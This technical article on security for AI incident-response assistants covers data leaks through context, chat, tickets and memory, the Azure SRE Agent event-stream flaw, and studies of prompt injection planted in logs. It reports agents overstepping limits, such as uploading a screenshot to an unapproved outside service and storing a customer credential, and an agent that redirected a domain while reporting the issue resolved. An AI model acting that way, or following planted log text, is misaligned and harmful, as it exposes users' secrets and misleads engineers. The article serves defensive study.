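A single password in a long report therefore limits the whole report to the few people allowed to know that password. The permitted audience can be even smaller, because facts may reveal more together than separately. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests agents on harmless tasks in which a sensitive conclusion can be drawn only by combining several tool results. In the shop, for example, many employees may be allowed to see that account 5512 ordered a pregnancy test, and others may be allowed to see that the account belongs to a colleague. A report containing both facts would reveal that the colleague may be pregnant.

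The rule is hard to apply because companies rarely write down A(x) for a log line, and because R(d) changes over time. If new members can see a channel's history, a contractor who joins next month can read today's messages.

### Seven ways out

| Exit | What leaves | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The whole context, at every step | The provider's systems, and its staff if the contract allows |
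| Incident chat channel | Findings and quoted log lines | Everyone in the channel, including later members |
| Ticket | The investigation summary | Support staff, contractors and sometimes the customer who reported the fault |
| Public status page | A description of the outage | Anyone |
| Live event stream | Prompts, commands and results as the assistant works | Any program that the service allows to connect |
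| Shared memory | Notes from earlier incidents | Whoever the assistant works for later |
| Outbound tool | The text or file in a web request or an email | The operator of the receiving service |

Koutidis and colleagues treat the model provider as "semi-trusted", meaning it must not receive unredacted personal or infrastructure data. A company can be less strict and agree by contract to let its provider process some customer data. It has no reason to do this for passwords, because the model doesn't need them.

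A status page can leak sensitive information without containing any secret values. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, counts leaks of the structure around data, such as schemas and metadata, as a separate category. "Some European customers can't pay" is enough for the public, while "Orders-db stopped accepting connections from release 4.8" also gives an intruder a database name and a version to study.

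Outbound tools are easy to overlook because the assistant may use them only to read something. In an account of its Azure SRE Agent's first year in production, Microsoft says the agent once had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for viewing images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read back the text. The image was Microsoft's own test data, but the agent could have uploaded a customer's screenshot in the same way.

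Incident-response assistants are gaining more routes through which data can leak. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* news page, the agent can now join Microsoft Teams as a member, work with other teams' agents, and investigate systems on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

### One password, from a stack trace to 400 people

Suppose the new checkout release prints the full connection string, including the password for the orders database, whenever it can't get a free database connection. The string appears in a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when an error occurred. At 240 failed requests a second, the password enters the log 14,400 times a minute. Only checkout itself and six database engineers are entitled to know it. The numbers of readers in this example are invented.

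| Time | Where the password is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Log store | 60 engineers |
| 14:03 | The assistant's context | The model provider |
| 14:05 | The summary in the incident channel | 400 employees and contractors |
| 14:06 | A ticket created from the summary | 900 employees and contractors |
| Next month | The assistant's memory | Anyone who asks about a similar incident |

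The password first leaks through the logs, before the assistant does anything, because 54 of the 60 engineers who can read them are not entitled to it. The assistant then raises the number of unentitled readers to at least 394 in five minutes.

The assistant quotes the stack trace because it supports the diagnosis by naming the database and showing that no connection was free. Reviewers want assistants to support their claims with evidence, which makes quotation more likely. A link to the log entry would serve reviewers almost as well, and the log store would check each reader's access. The summary needs only one sentence: "Checkout has run out of connections to the orders database since this afternoon's release."

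Deleting the message doesn't undo the leak, because the ticket and the memory have their own copies. The team has to change the password, which during an outage can cause a second failure if one service keeps using the old password. The team might reasonably finish the rollback first, since that takes minutes and stops the release from printing the password.

Azure SRE Agent made a similar mistake with a real secret. According to Microsoft, the agent came across a credential in a customer's code repository while investigating a problem. It repeated the credential in its report and also stored a copy in its memory, next to a warning against using it. Microsoft points out that nobody's procedure for replacing credentials covers investigation summaries or memory stores. It would have been safer to report the file and line number instead, so the owner could find and replace the credential.

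Copies like these can last a long time. Microsoft's *Security Overview* for the product says that the service discards raw query results after processing them. But the service keeps conversation threads until someone deletes them, and these can include excerpts from the results. A password in an excerpt would stay in the thread even after the log line it came from expired.

### The Azure SRE Agent flaw

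The most serious publicly known leak from an incident-response assistant went through the live event stream of Azure SRE Agent, which can restart services, roll back deployments and connect to ticketing systems. A component called the SignalR hub passes the agent's messages to connected programs while the agent works.

Outsiders could connect too, according to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)*, which summarises a write-up that the security company Enclave published on 20 April 2026. Enclave's Yanir Tsarimi needed only a free Azure account, the predictable web address of a customer's agent, and about 15 lines of Python. The hub checked that his login token was valid but not that he belonged to the organisation that owned the agent. He could then watch the agent's prompts, its commands and their output, including live deployment credentials.

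MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the official record of CVE-2026-32173, a flaw that exposed data but didn't allow an attacker to change anything. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 10 March 2026 and published the entry on 2 April. It rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, or "High". The attack was simple, worked over the network, and required no privileges and no action by the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had no update to install.

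The record classifies the flaw as improper authentication, a failure to verify who a caller is. Tsarimi logged in correctly with his own account, so a longer password or a second login factor would not have helped. The missing check was closer to authorisation, which determines what a caller may see.

STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) lists a lower score, 7.5. Its inputs match Microsoft's except for "scope", which records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. Microsoft's choice of "changed" seems right, since the hub was the faulty component but the exposed credentials gave access to other systems.

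There is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 3 April, but that was more than two weeks before Enclave published its method. A Network World report reposted on longform.social quotes the researcher as saying that victims "had no way to detect it", because a connection left no trace on their side. The lack of customer reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody listened in. Enclave advised organisations that had used the agent during its preview period to treat that period as potentially exposed and review every credential that had passed through the agent.

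A single access fault in an assistant does so much damage because the assistant brings together data from systems that normally protect themselves separately. In the shop, the log store, the code repository, the ticket system and the database each have their own list of permitted users. The assistant is on all of these lists. If Dᵢ is the data it reads from system i while an outsider is watching, then

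exposed data = D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ

The outsider only has to pass the stream's access check to see data from all n systems. The systems' access logs show nothing unusual, because each one records an ordinary request by the assistant. The assistant also selects the material that matters for the incident, so the outsider doesn't have to search for it. However, the outsider sees only what the assistant handles during the connection, which is usually much less than everything it could read. A captured credential removes this limit if it lets the outsider log in to the other system directly.

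Four months later, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product, a missing authorisation check that let someone who already had some access gain more. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) lists the flaw as published on 6 August, with a severity score of 9.9. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the same one-sentence description as Lutra's and rates the flaw "Critical".

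Unlike the April flaw, the August flaw could affect the integrity and availability of systems as well as expose data. Neither entry covers how an attack would work or whether the two flaws are related. The August flaw shows that fixing the event stream did not remove every access fault from the product.

### How often agents disclose data without an attacker

No one has published a leak rate for incident-response assistants in ordinary use. The nearest measurement comes from simulated office work. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 scenarios in which an employee asks an agent to find information and send it to someone, and nobody tries to trick the agent. In the standard version, the agent finds four items the recipient needs and four the recipient should not see. The sensitive items include contracts, personnel records, infrastructure logs and credentials.

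| Model | Cases with at least one sensitive item disclosed | Necessary items delivered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate of the nine models tested, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models that delivered more of the necessary items tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.40). All nine models have newer successors. Another language model simulated the office tools, and a model judged the results, agreeing with human judges 83% to 91% of the time.

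When the user listed relevant sources for GPT-5 to consult, its disclosure rate nearly doubled and it delivered less of the necessary information. Asking it to be thorough had a similar but smaller effect. Incident requests often do both, as in "find the root cause, check the logs, the config and last week's tickets, and include all the details".

Agents disclosed more to the sender's superiors than to subordinates, and generally more to colleagues than to outsiders. If this pattern carries over to incidents, a leak is more likely in an internal channel of 400 people than in an email to a supplier.

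These rates also depend on the test's design, which put sensitive items in front of the agent every time. For a real assistant,

P(leak) = P(sensitive data in context) × P(disclosed | in context)

*CI-Work* estimates only how often a model leaks sensitive data that is already in its context. If 30% of investigations put sensitive data there (an invented figure) and the model leaked it at GPT-5's rate, about 8% of investigations would leak something. Redaction reduces how often sensitive data enters the context, while a better model or prompt reduces how often the model leaks it.

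A follow-up question can lead an assistant to disclose data that its first report omitted. Zhang and colleagues, whose privacy test also measured unnecessary reading, questioned their ten agents after each task. The agents disclosed protected data in 16.67% to 57.53% of cases, depending on the model. For every agent, this rate was higher than the rate of unnecessary reading, so limiting what an assistant reads doesn't determine what it will tell people who ask. In a checkout incident, a contractor in the incident channel could ask "which customers were affected?" and get a list of names.

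As with unnecessary reading, privacy instructions help only partly, and in *CI-Work* they also made GPT-5 leave out more useful content. Telling it to withhold sensitive data lowered its disclosure rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also lowered the share of necessary items it delivered from 93% to 81%. Asking it to consider whether each item suited the sender and recipient lowered disclosure about as much, to 22.1%, and it still delivered 85% of the necessary items.

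### Removing secrets before the model reads them

Redaction replaces sensitive text with a neutral marker. If software redacts a log line before it enters the context, the original text can't reach the provider, the channel or the memory through that line. The software can only redact text it recognises as sensitive, and redaction can also remove evidence.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on synthetic records of automated data workflows, 210 with a planted fault and 30 without. The researchers prepared each record in several ways and gave it to a diagnostic program that could propose a repair, then ran the repair and checked the output. A separate program tried to identify the customer from the same record, given a list of 32.

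| Version of the record | Faults handled correctly, of 210 | Customer's identifier still exposed, of 240 | Customer singled out, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Redaction by fixed patterns | 140 | 163 | 225 |
| Presidio, a widely used redaction tool | 184 | 235 | 202 |
| Counts and other metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent placeholders | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Redaction by fixed patterns did badly both at keeping the details needed for diagnosis and at hiding private data. In one case, a workflow should have returned 64 records for customer A but returned 16 for customer B. Redaction hid both names, so the diagnostic program couldn't detect that the records belonged to the wrong customer. It also missed A's email address, which appeared in encoded form inside a notification.

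The last column makes the unchanged records look safer than they are. These records often named other customers too, so the identifying program found several equally good matches. Redaction removed some of the other customers' names but left the correct one.

Consistent placeholders give each customer one code throughout a record, so the diagnostic program could see that A and B differ without learning either name. Xu and colleagues generated the codes with secret keys and compared two methods, one using the same key for a whole batch of records and the other using a new key for each record. With a single key, a linking program could always distinguish pairs of records about the same customer and data from other pairs. With separate keys, it did no better than chance in one of three workflows but was still right about 96% of the time in another. A new key for each incident therefore helps,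 but other details can still connect incidents.

Xu and colleagues also tried having trusted software make the comparison and report only the result, such as "none of these records belong to the requested customer". This also produced 210 correct outcomes and revealed no identifiers. On a separate set of 42 faults, a second diagnostic program with different rules succeeded on all 42 with placeholders, 39 with reported comparisons and 28 with fixed-pattern redaction.

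Reporting only the result of a comparison works particularly well for passwords. If checkout can't log in to its database because someone changed the password in only one place, diagnosing the problem requires checking whether the two stored passwords match. Software can compare them and report a mismatch to the assistant without revealing either one.

The zeros in the table are a best case, because the placeholder software covered the same identifier formats that the identifying program searched for. Numbers can also identify people. An attacker who already knew how many rows each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of 240 records under every method. Removing seven count fields stopped this attack without losing any repairs. The diagnostic programs used fixed rules, so a language model might handle missing text better or worse.

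How much redaction impairs diagnosis depends on the fault. Given only metadata, the first diagnostic program detected 115 of 120 structural faults, such as an incomplete scan, but none of the 60 faults that involved the wrong customer's records. Checkout's exhausted connection pool resembles the structural faults, but diagnosing a failure that affected only certain customers would call for consistent placeholders.

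An average miss rate can be misleading for secrets. The checkout release prints the same connection string in every stack trace, so a filter either recognises the format and catches all 14,400 copies a minute or misses them all. Searching for the company's actual passwords, including their common encoded forms, is more reliable than guessing from patterns. It still misses secrets the company doesn't know about, like the one in the customer's repository, and the filter needs strong protection because it can recognise every password.

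Keeping the password out of the log is better still, since that would also have protected it from the 54 engineers. Automated code review may not be enough. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) found that language models struggle to notice when logging code lacks masking or redaction, and recommends that people check for such omissions.

Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it, but has not published how often the filter misses them. Its production system already keeps the agent's login credentials away from the model. Each command gets a meaningless handle instead of a credential, and a proxy outside the agent's environment swaps in the real one. Each handle works once, for one operation at one destination. This protects the credentials the agent uses, but not a password that appears in a log as ordinary text.

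### Checking where the data is going

A second check can examine each message before it leaves. Koutidis and colleagues place a model between the assistant and its readers to block replies that contain personal data, private network addresses or connection strings. They measured how well their system stops attacks but not how many leaks this check catches.

Their check applies the same rule to every reader, which is too strict for some and may be too lenient for others. An on-call engineer may need the private address of a failing server, but the public never does. Under the audience rule, software would check the contents of each message against who can read it at its destination. It could send the address to a channel of eight engineers, remove it from messages to the channel of 400, and require a fixed template for the status page.

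To do this, the software has to know which data went into a message. It could label each tool result with its permitted audience and restrict each message to people allowed to see every result the assistant has read. But this quickly becomes unworkable. If only six people may see the database password, then once the assistant reads a line containing it, only those six can receive anything it writes afterwards, even "checkout is failing in the EU". Redacting the password before the assistant reads it avoids most of these restrictions. Where restrictions remain, trusted software can fill in a short report with fields such as service, region, error type and number of failed requests, and send that to the larger audience.

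Checking with another model also takes time. In Koutidis and colleagues' system, a message that passes the checks requires three model calls instead of one, and the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single Apple computer. If each step of a 68-step investigation took that long, the investigation would take 16 minutes, during which about 230,000 more checkout requests would fail. Faster hardware would reduce the delay, but checking only the few messages that leave the company or go to a large group makes more sense.

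Network limits block connections to destinations that the assistant should never contact. Microsoft's agent now runs in an environment that blocks all outgoing connections except approved ones, so the upload to the text-recognition service would fail. This control is more dependable than a filter because it doesn't have to recognise sensitive data. However, it doesn't stop the assistant from sending sensitive data to an approved destination. An assistant that may use GitHub to read code could also post a log there, unless the rule limits it to particular repositories and operations.

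### Separating the memory of different incidents

An assistant that keeps data from past incidents in memory can reveal it to people who were not involved in them. The risk is greatest when one assistant serves several customers, such as at a company that runs online shops for other businesses.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested shared memory in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 99 users. The software stored 763 past logins in one collection and retrieved the five best matches for each task. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the results included another user's credential. Across 54 combinations of settings, this share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only separate stores for each user reduced it to zero.

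The agents seldom used the credentials they saw in this way. In the main tests, one model used them in at most 3 of 60 runs and another in none of 30. The data has still leaked under the audience rule, because it is in a context where it doesn't belong and the assistant might quote it.

Misuse became common when the memory lacked the user's own credential and presented a single credential belonging to someone else as the user's. Seven models used that credential in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In a separate comparison, adding the owner's name to each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Naming the owner is a simple way to prevent wrong-target actions, but it doesn't prevent disclosure, since the model still reads the credential.

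Access checks at retrieval can work as well as separate stores. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak, by Mudgal and colleagues, in which an assistant's searches of a shared store returned other users' entries. Splitting the store, filtering by owner, and checking each result's owner were each enough to block this. Separate stores still seem safer, because any search path that skips the filter can leak entries.

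Azure SRE Agent gives each agent its own storage, so customers don't share memory. Colleagues on one team may share an agent, so Microsoft also restricts the memories each person can see according to their role. Without that restriction, a junior employee who can't open the logs could get the orders password by asking the assistant what it remembers about the last database incident.

The strictest policy is to start each incident with an empty memory and delete it afterwards. But when a fault recurs, the assistant can't reuse what it learned last time unless an engineer has copied the lesson into a runbook.

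If the team keeps memory between incidents, ordinary software rather than the model should use the authenticated session to record which customer and incident each note belongs to. When So and colleagues deliberately labeled a credential with the wrong owner's name, much of the misuse returned, so letting a model guess the owner from a ticket's text could defeat the control.

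## Misleading text planted in logs by outsiders

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that steers the model as if it were an instruction or trusted advice. An incident-response assistant is exposed to it because outsiders write part of the telemetry. When a payment fails on checkout-prod-eu, the error log may include the name, delivery note or discount code that the customer typed, so that engineers can reproduce the fault, and anyone on the internet can fill in the same form.

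Visitors also supply text without typing it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists request parameters, the names of stored files and the string that identifies a browser. Cloud providers rightly record all of these unchanged, because an altered log is poor evidence, so even an accurate log can contain text written by a stranger.

Suppose one of checkout's failed requests contains a false explanation of the outage and recommends a repair that would make the service easier to attack. The assistant reads it in a sample of error lines, accepts it and carries out the repair. This can happen even with an up-to-date runbook and a credential limited to checkout-prod-eu, because the assistant is allowed to make the harmful change there. If the assistant can send data to outside services, planted text could also lead it to send log excerpts to the wrong place.

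Planted text can do harm even if nothing in the system changes. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists suppressed alerts, misdirected investigations and analyses that never reach a conclusion. The paper is about security teams, but a checkout engineer can also lose an hour to a false lead.

### Plausible explanations worked and crude orders failed

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues ran the most detailed test, described in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026). They attacked assistants in three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. The attacker could use only each application's public interface and knew nothing about its internals or the assistant.

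The assistants used two designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Flash adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. Each design ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the attacker had one of three goals. Pasquini and colleagues tested 36 combinations five times each, for 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the assistant proposed or carried out the repair the attacker wanted.

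| What varied | Average success of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, shop 92%, hotel site 82% |
| Assistant design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Attacker's goal | Return to a version with known flaws 93%, install software from an untrusted source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The overall average was 90%, though the paper's breakdown lists 20 failures, which would make it 89%. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

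None of the applications had a fault. The attacker's own failing requests pushed the error count over the alert threshold, so an outsider doesn't have to wait for a real incident. In a separate test, the assistant inspected the system on a schedule, with no alert, and the attack still worked in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the most resistant pairing.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary injections, which openly tell the model to drop its task or pretend to be something else. They tested these on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The assistant identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and mostly ignored it in the rest. Instead of giving such orders, the successful texts offered a wrong but believable cause for the errors and a repair to match, which fitted the assistant's task of finding a cause and a repair.

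Repair advice does not belong in a log line, so an alert reader could have rejected these texts. GPT-4.1 rejected them more often than GPT-4o, but not nearly often enough. The assistants also tended to include true details about the system when explaining the false cause, which makes the explanation more persuasive to a human reviewer.

The hotel site was the hardest to attack because it logged only the web addresses of requests, which left outsiders little room to plant readable text. Logging less free text therefore helps somewhat, though attacks on this site still succeeded 82% of the time.

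### Tests on newer models

OpenAI has replaced both of the models in that study several times. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including two Claude models from that year. Each model acted as a debugging assistant and read logs, error reports and build output containing one of 32 planted texts, with five trials per text. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. Shah also gave the models ten harmless records to see how often they issued risky commands anyway. The table shows six of the eight models.

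| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any risky command | Issued a risky command after harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column suggests that some newer models resist planted commands much better, but the other two columns complicate this. Sonnet never issued a planted command, but it issued other risky commands in 31 of the 160 trials with planted text and none of the 50 with harmless records, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Opus issued risky commands about as often with harmless records as with planted text, so its 15.6% rate may have little to do with the attack. Some of the harmless records described incidents that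 engineers had already resolved, including the steps they took, and a model that repeats those steps is dangerous even without an attacker.

Models sometimes acted on an attack even after detecting it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified part of a planted command as suspicious, removed that part and issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

Sonnet's 0% is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. GPT-4o followed the attacker in 96% of trials in Pasquini and colleagues' study but issued the planted command in 52.5% of Shah's. The studies used different measures. Pasquini and colleagues also tailored their texts to each application, whereas Shah wrote a fixed set by hand. Tailored text might also do better against Claude. An outsider can also try repeatedly. If each attempt against Opus had an independent 8.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 60%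 of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again.

Telling the models to report their findings and execute no repairs reduced the rate of issuing the planted command (first column) to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued it in 30% of trials. However, an assistant that follows this instruction can't make legitimate repairs either. A read-only credential has the same drawback, but it works even if the model fails to follow the instruction.

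None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which lead the repair benchmarks. Both may well resist planted text better, but nobody has published a comparable test of either.

### Summaries are the easiest to distort

An assistant that can't run commands can still mislead its readers. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied this in security monitoring, where a model reads logs to find attacks and the attacker wants it to overlook one. They ran every combination of four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks, which made 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded an attack and carried planted text. They tested only GPT-4o mini, a small, old model.

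| Task | Average success with no defence | Average success with the strictest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Label each entry as benign or malicious | 21% | 12% |
| Summarise the incident | 38% | 16% |
| Recommend a response | 21% | 8% |

Success rates for different kinds of text varied widely around the averages. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. With no defence in place, false claims to speak for the security team got 68% of malicious entries labelled benign. In summaries, text that imitated the format of the surrounding log succeeded 96% of the time. These summaries usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it benign, so software that searches only for a wrong verdict would miss almost all of these cases.

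A small model seems unlikely to omit attacks from its summaries without planted text, because one of the four kinds of planted text had a success rate of 0% on the same task.

Stricter defences didn't always help. Marking log fields as untrusted data in the prompt reduced the share of entries on which false claims of authority worked from 68% to 15%. Also restricting the model to a fixed set of answers raised it to 33%. A fixed set prevents unexpected output, but the model can still choose the wrong answer.

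These results don't transfer directly to outages, since the model had no tools and no other evidence to consult. An assistant that summarises checkout's errors could count failures by release and notice that a planted explanation doesn't fit. Tools could also leave an assistant more exposed, as Pandey and Bhujang suspect, because there is more for an attacker to reach.

### Real products

Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw in Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains and summarises cloud logs. An outsider could send a request that left text in a log, and that text could steer the assistant when a user asked about the log. According to Tenable, the user saw the planted text only after opening a panel of additional details. Google had fixed the flaw by the time SiliconANGLE (2025) covered it on 30 September.

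Two later demonstrations by Tenet Security involved coding agents, not incident-response assistants. In the first, an analyst asked an agent to review requests that a company's Cloudflare firewall had blocked. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the firewall logs each blocked request word for word, so the attacker's text still reaches the agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the agent then redirected the company's web address to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved.

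The other demonstration used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites. The key for submitting reports is public by design, so anyone can submit a false report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85% across popular coding agents. Some agents followed the false reports even when told to ignore untrusted data. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* adds that agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Sentry responded with a content filter, but a broader fix is difficult. All these figures come from Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks.

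### Replacing outside text with labels

Filters that detect injections are an obvious defence, but their scores depend heavily on the type of attack. Koutidis and colleagues, whose filter also checks outgoing messages, raised the share of malicious log entries caught from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines. Their test set consisted of known attack prompts placed inside log entries. Against the plausible explanations in Pasquini and colleagues' study, two of three existing filters caught nothing and the best caught 15%. Such attacks are hard to detect because a false explanation of a fault looks much like a true one.

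Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, doesn't try to judge whether text is malicious. It removes everything an outsider could have written from the telemetry, honest or not. Most of the work happens before the assistant goes into service:

1. Software lists the places where the application accepts input, and the developers add any it missed.
2. It submits a unique harmless marker through each of them and searches all logs, metrics and traces for that marker. Any field that contains the marker is one an outsider can fill.
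3. For each affected kind of log entry, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones. Software checks the template against the entries and sends it back if it doesn't match. Engineers should check it too. Strictly structured data needs only a schema, which software can derive directly.
4. During an incident, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces outsiders' text with a neutral label before the model reads it.

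If a checkout log entry reads "no account found for" followed by text the visitor typed, a label replaces that text and the assistant receives "no account found for User#12". The same text always gets the same label, as with the placeholders that hide customers' identities. The original log stays unchanged for engineers.

The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

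This is a strong result, but the test favoured the defence. AIOpsShield found the fields that outsiders can fill with the same software that the attack used to reach them, so it was likely to cover exactly the entries that the attack would use. An attacker with a different tool, or more patience, might find a field that the setup missed. If an application has n kinds of entry that outsiders can influence and the setup misses each with probability q, then

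P(at least one gap) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 132 kinds of entry and a miss rate of 1%, assumed for illustration, the chance of at least one gap is 73%. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the source code and an attacker usually can't. That is fair if someone on the defending side does read it. The formula also ignores the chance that the attacker won't find the gap.

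New releases make coverage harder to maintain. Checkout's faulty release began printing a new stack trace, which would have no template unless the team had repeated the setup before deploying. Many incidents start with a deployment, which is also when the templates are most likely to be out of date. The team can run the marker test automatically on every release and withhold any kind of entry that has no template. Withholding these entries is safer than passing them through, but it may hide the message that explains the fault.

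AIOpsShield also covers only telemetry. Outsiders can write in support tickets, and sometimes in documents or chat messages that the assistant reads. These are mostly free text, so templates don't help much.

### When the diagnosis needs what the user typed

AIOpsShield is based on the assumption that text from outsiders rarely helps to explain a fault. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by running Flash with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 tasks, with no attack. Flash succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

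The difference is negligible, but the test had little chance of finding a larger one. All 12 tasks came from two faults, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on anything a customer types. The assistant failed every run of five tasks, with and without the defence, so those tasks couldn't show any harm.

Some faults depend on outside text. Checkout might fail only for names with an accent, or for one discount code. With labels, the assistant could see that fifty different users had failed but not that all their names contained an "é". A fault can also depend on the browser's identification string. In the Huawei incident described earlier, the errors pointed to a single version of the client software. If the version number appeared inside a longer string that varied between devices, each device would get its own label and the assistant would not see the pattern.

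Trusted software can recover much of this information. It could report a field's length, whether the field contains unusual characters, or which entry it matches on a fixed list of client versions. The assistant would then read "contains a non-English letter" instead of the name. Someone has to anticipate which properties matter, and an engineer can open the original log to check any others.

Another approach keeps the text but labels where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia want the software around the model to attach such a trust label to every tool result and carry it through later summaries. They point out that one untrusted entry can then make a whole summary untrusted. Labels for permitted audiences have the same problem, but with trust labels it would affect almost every investigation, since most include logs with outside text. Removing the text early avoids this problem and also keeps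 planted text out of the assistant's long-term memory, from which it could return in a later incident.

### Limiting the assistant to a closed list of actions

A closed action list limits what the model can do if planted text misleads it. Koutidis and colleagues built one for security incidents. Their model chooses from six kinds of action, such as blocking a network address, stopping a process or disabling a user account, and supplies the target, but it can't write commands. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then builds the command from a template and scans it for anything dangerous.

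A test of the list used 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six would have correctly blocked the attacker's address. One would have stopped a process but took its target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected it. The other four would have blocked an address when the right response was to disable an account. The system required manual approval for every action and nobody approved any, so the controls have not yet been tested on a live command.

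Like any validity check, the format check can pass a wrong target, such as the payment provider's address. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still influence which action and target the model outputs.

For checkout, a list might contain a rollback, a restart, a small increase in the number of database connections, and a call to the on-call engineer. Two of the three goals in Pasquini and colleagues' study would be impossible, because nothing on the list installs outside software or changes a security setting. The third goal, a return to a version with known flaws, worked most often in the study. A rollback can achieve it, so the team would have to restrict rollbacks to releases it still considers safe.

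| Situation | AIOpsShield | Closed action list |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a log field with a template | The model never reads it | The model may choose a wrong action from the list |
| Planted text in a field without one, or in a ticket | The model reads it | The list still limits the damage |
| False summary for the engineer | Prevented if the field has a template | No effect |
| Fault that depends on what customers typed | Harder to diagnose | No effect on the diagnosis |
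| Repair that nobody foresaw | No effect | An engineer has to do it |

The list is the better first control for an assistant that can change production, since it doesn't require finding every field an outsider can fill. It also limits the damage from accidental errors, such as a misdiagnosis or an old runbook. However, it restricts which repairs the assistant can make. Koutidis and colleagues concede that patching software or reverting a configuration would need either a longer list or human approval, and every addition to the list gives an attacker another option.

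The list has to be enforced outside the model. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026), Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix sells monitoring software, describes a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint allows read queries automatically, can require approval for changes and blocks destructive actions. Coralogix tests it by trying to get the same forbidden result in several ways, and counts a test as passed only if nothing outside changed. This standard is sensible because an assistant that can't delete a database directly may still be able to run a script that does.

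A read-only assistant can't make repairs, so a closed list of allowed repairs adds little. Its main risk from planted text is a misleading diagnosis, which an engineer with full access may act on. The first defense should therefore be to replace outsiders' text before the model reads it.

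## What human approval catches and what it misses

An assistant that needs approval for its changes asks the on-call engineer before making each one. The request usually shows the assistant's summary, the command, and buttons to approve or reject it. For example, the engineer might see "Roll back checkout to fix the connection errors" above `kubectl rollout undo deployment/checkout`. The command doesn't specify a namespace, and nothing else on the screen shows which one it will run in.

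| Failure | What the engineer needs to know | What the usual screen leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Which resource the command will change, and whether it is the one that is failing | The resolved target, if the command relies on a default or a label |
| Stale runbook | Whether each step is still correct for the live system | When someone last tested the runbook, and the current role of orders-db-2 |
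| Overcollection | Which fields the assistant will read, and how many lines | Usually everything, because reading seldom needs approval |
| Data leak | Where the contents of a message came from and who can read it | The source data and the size of the audience |

Approval does little to prevent overcollection in coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that replaces the human approver in the company's coding agent and allows file reads and searches without checking them. Asking a person to approve every read would hardly work, since an assistant may issue more than twenty read commands before its first repair.

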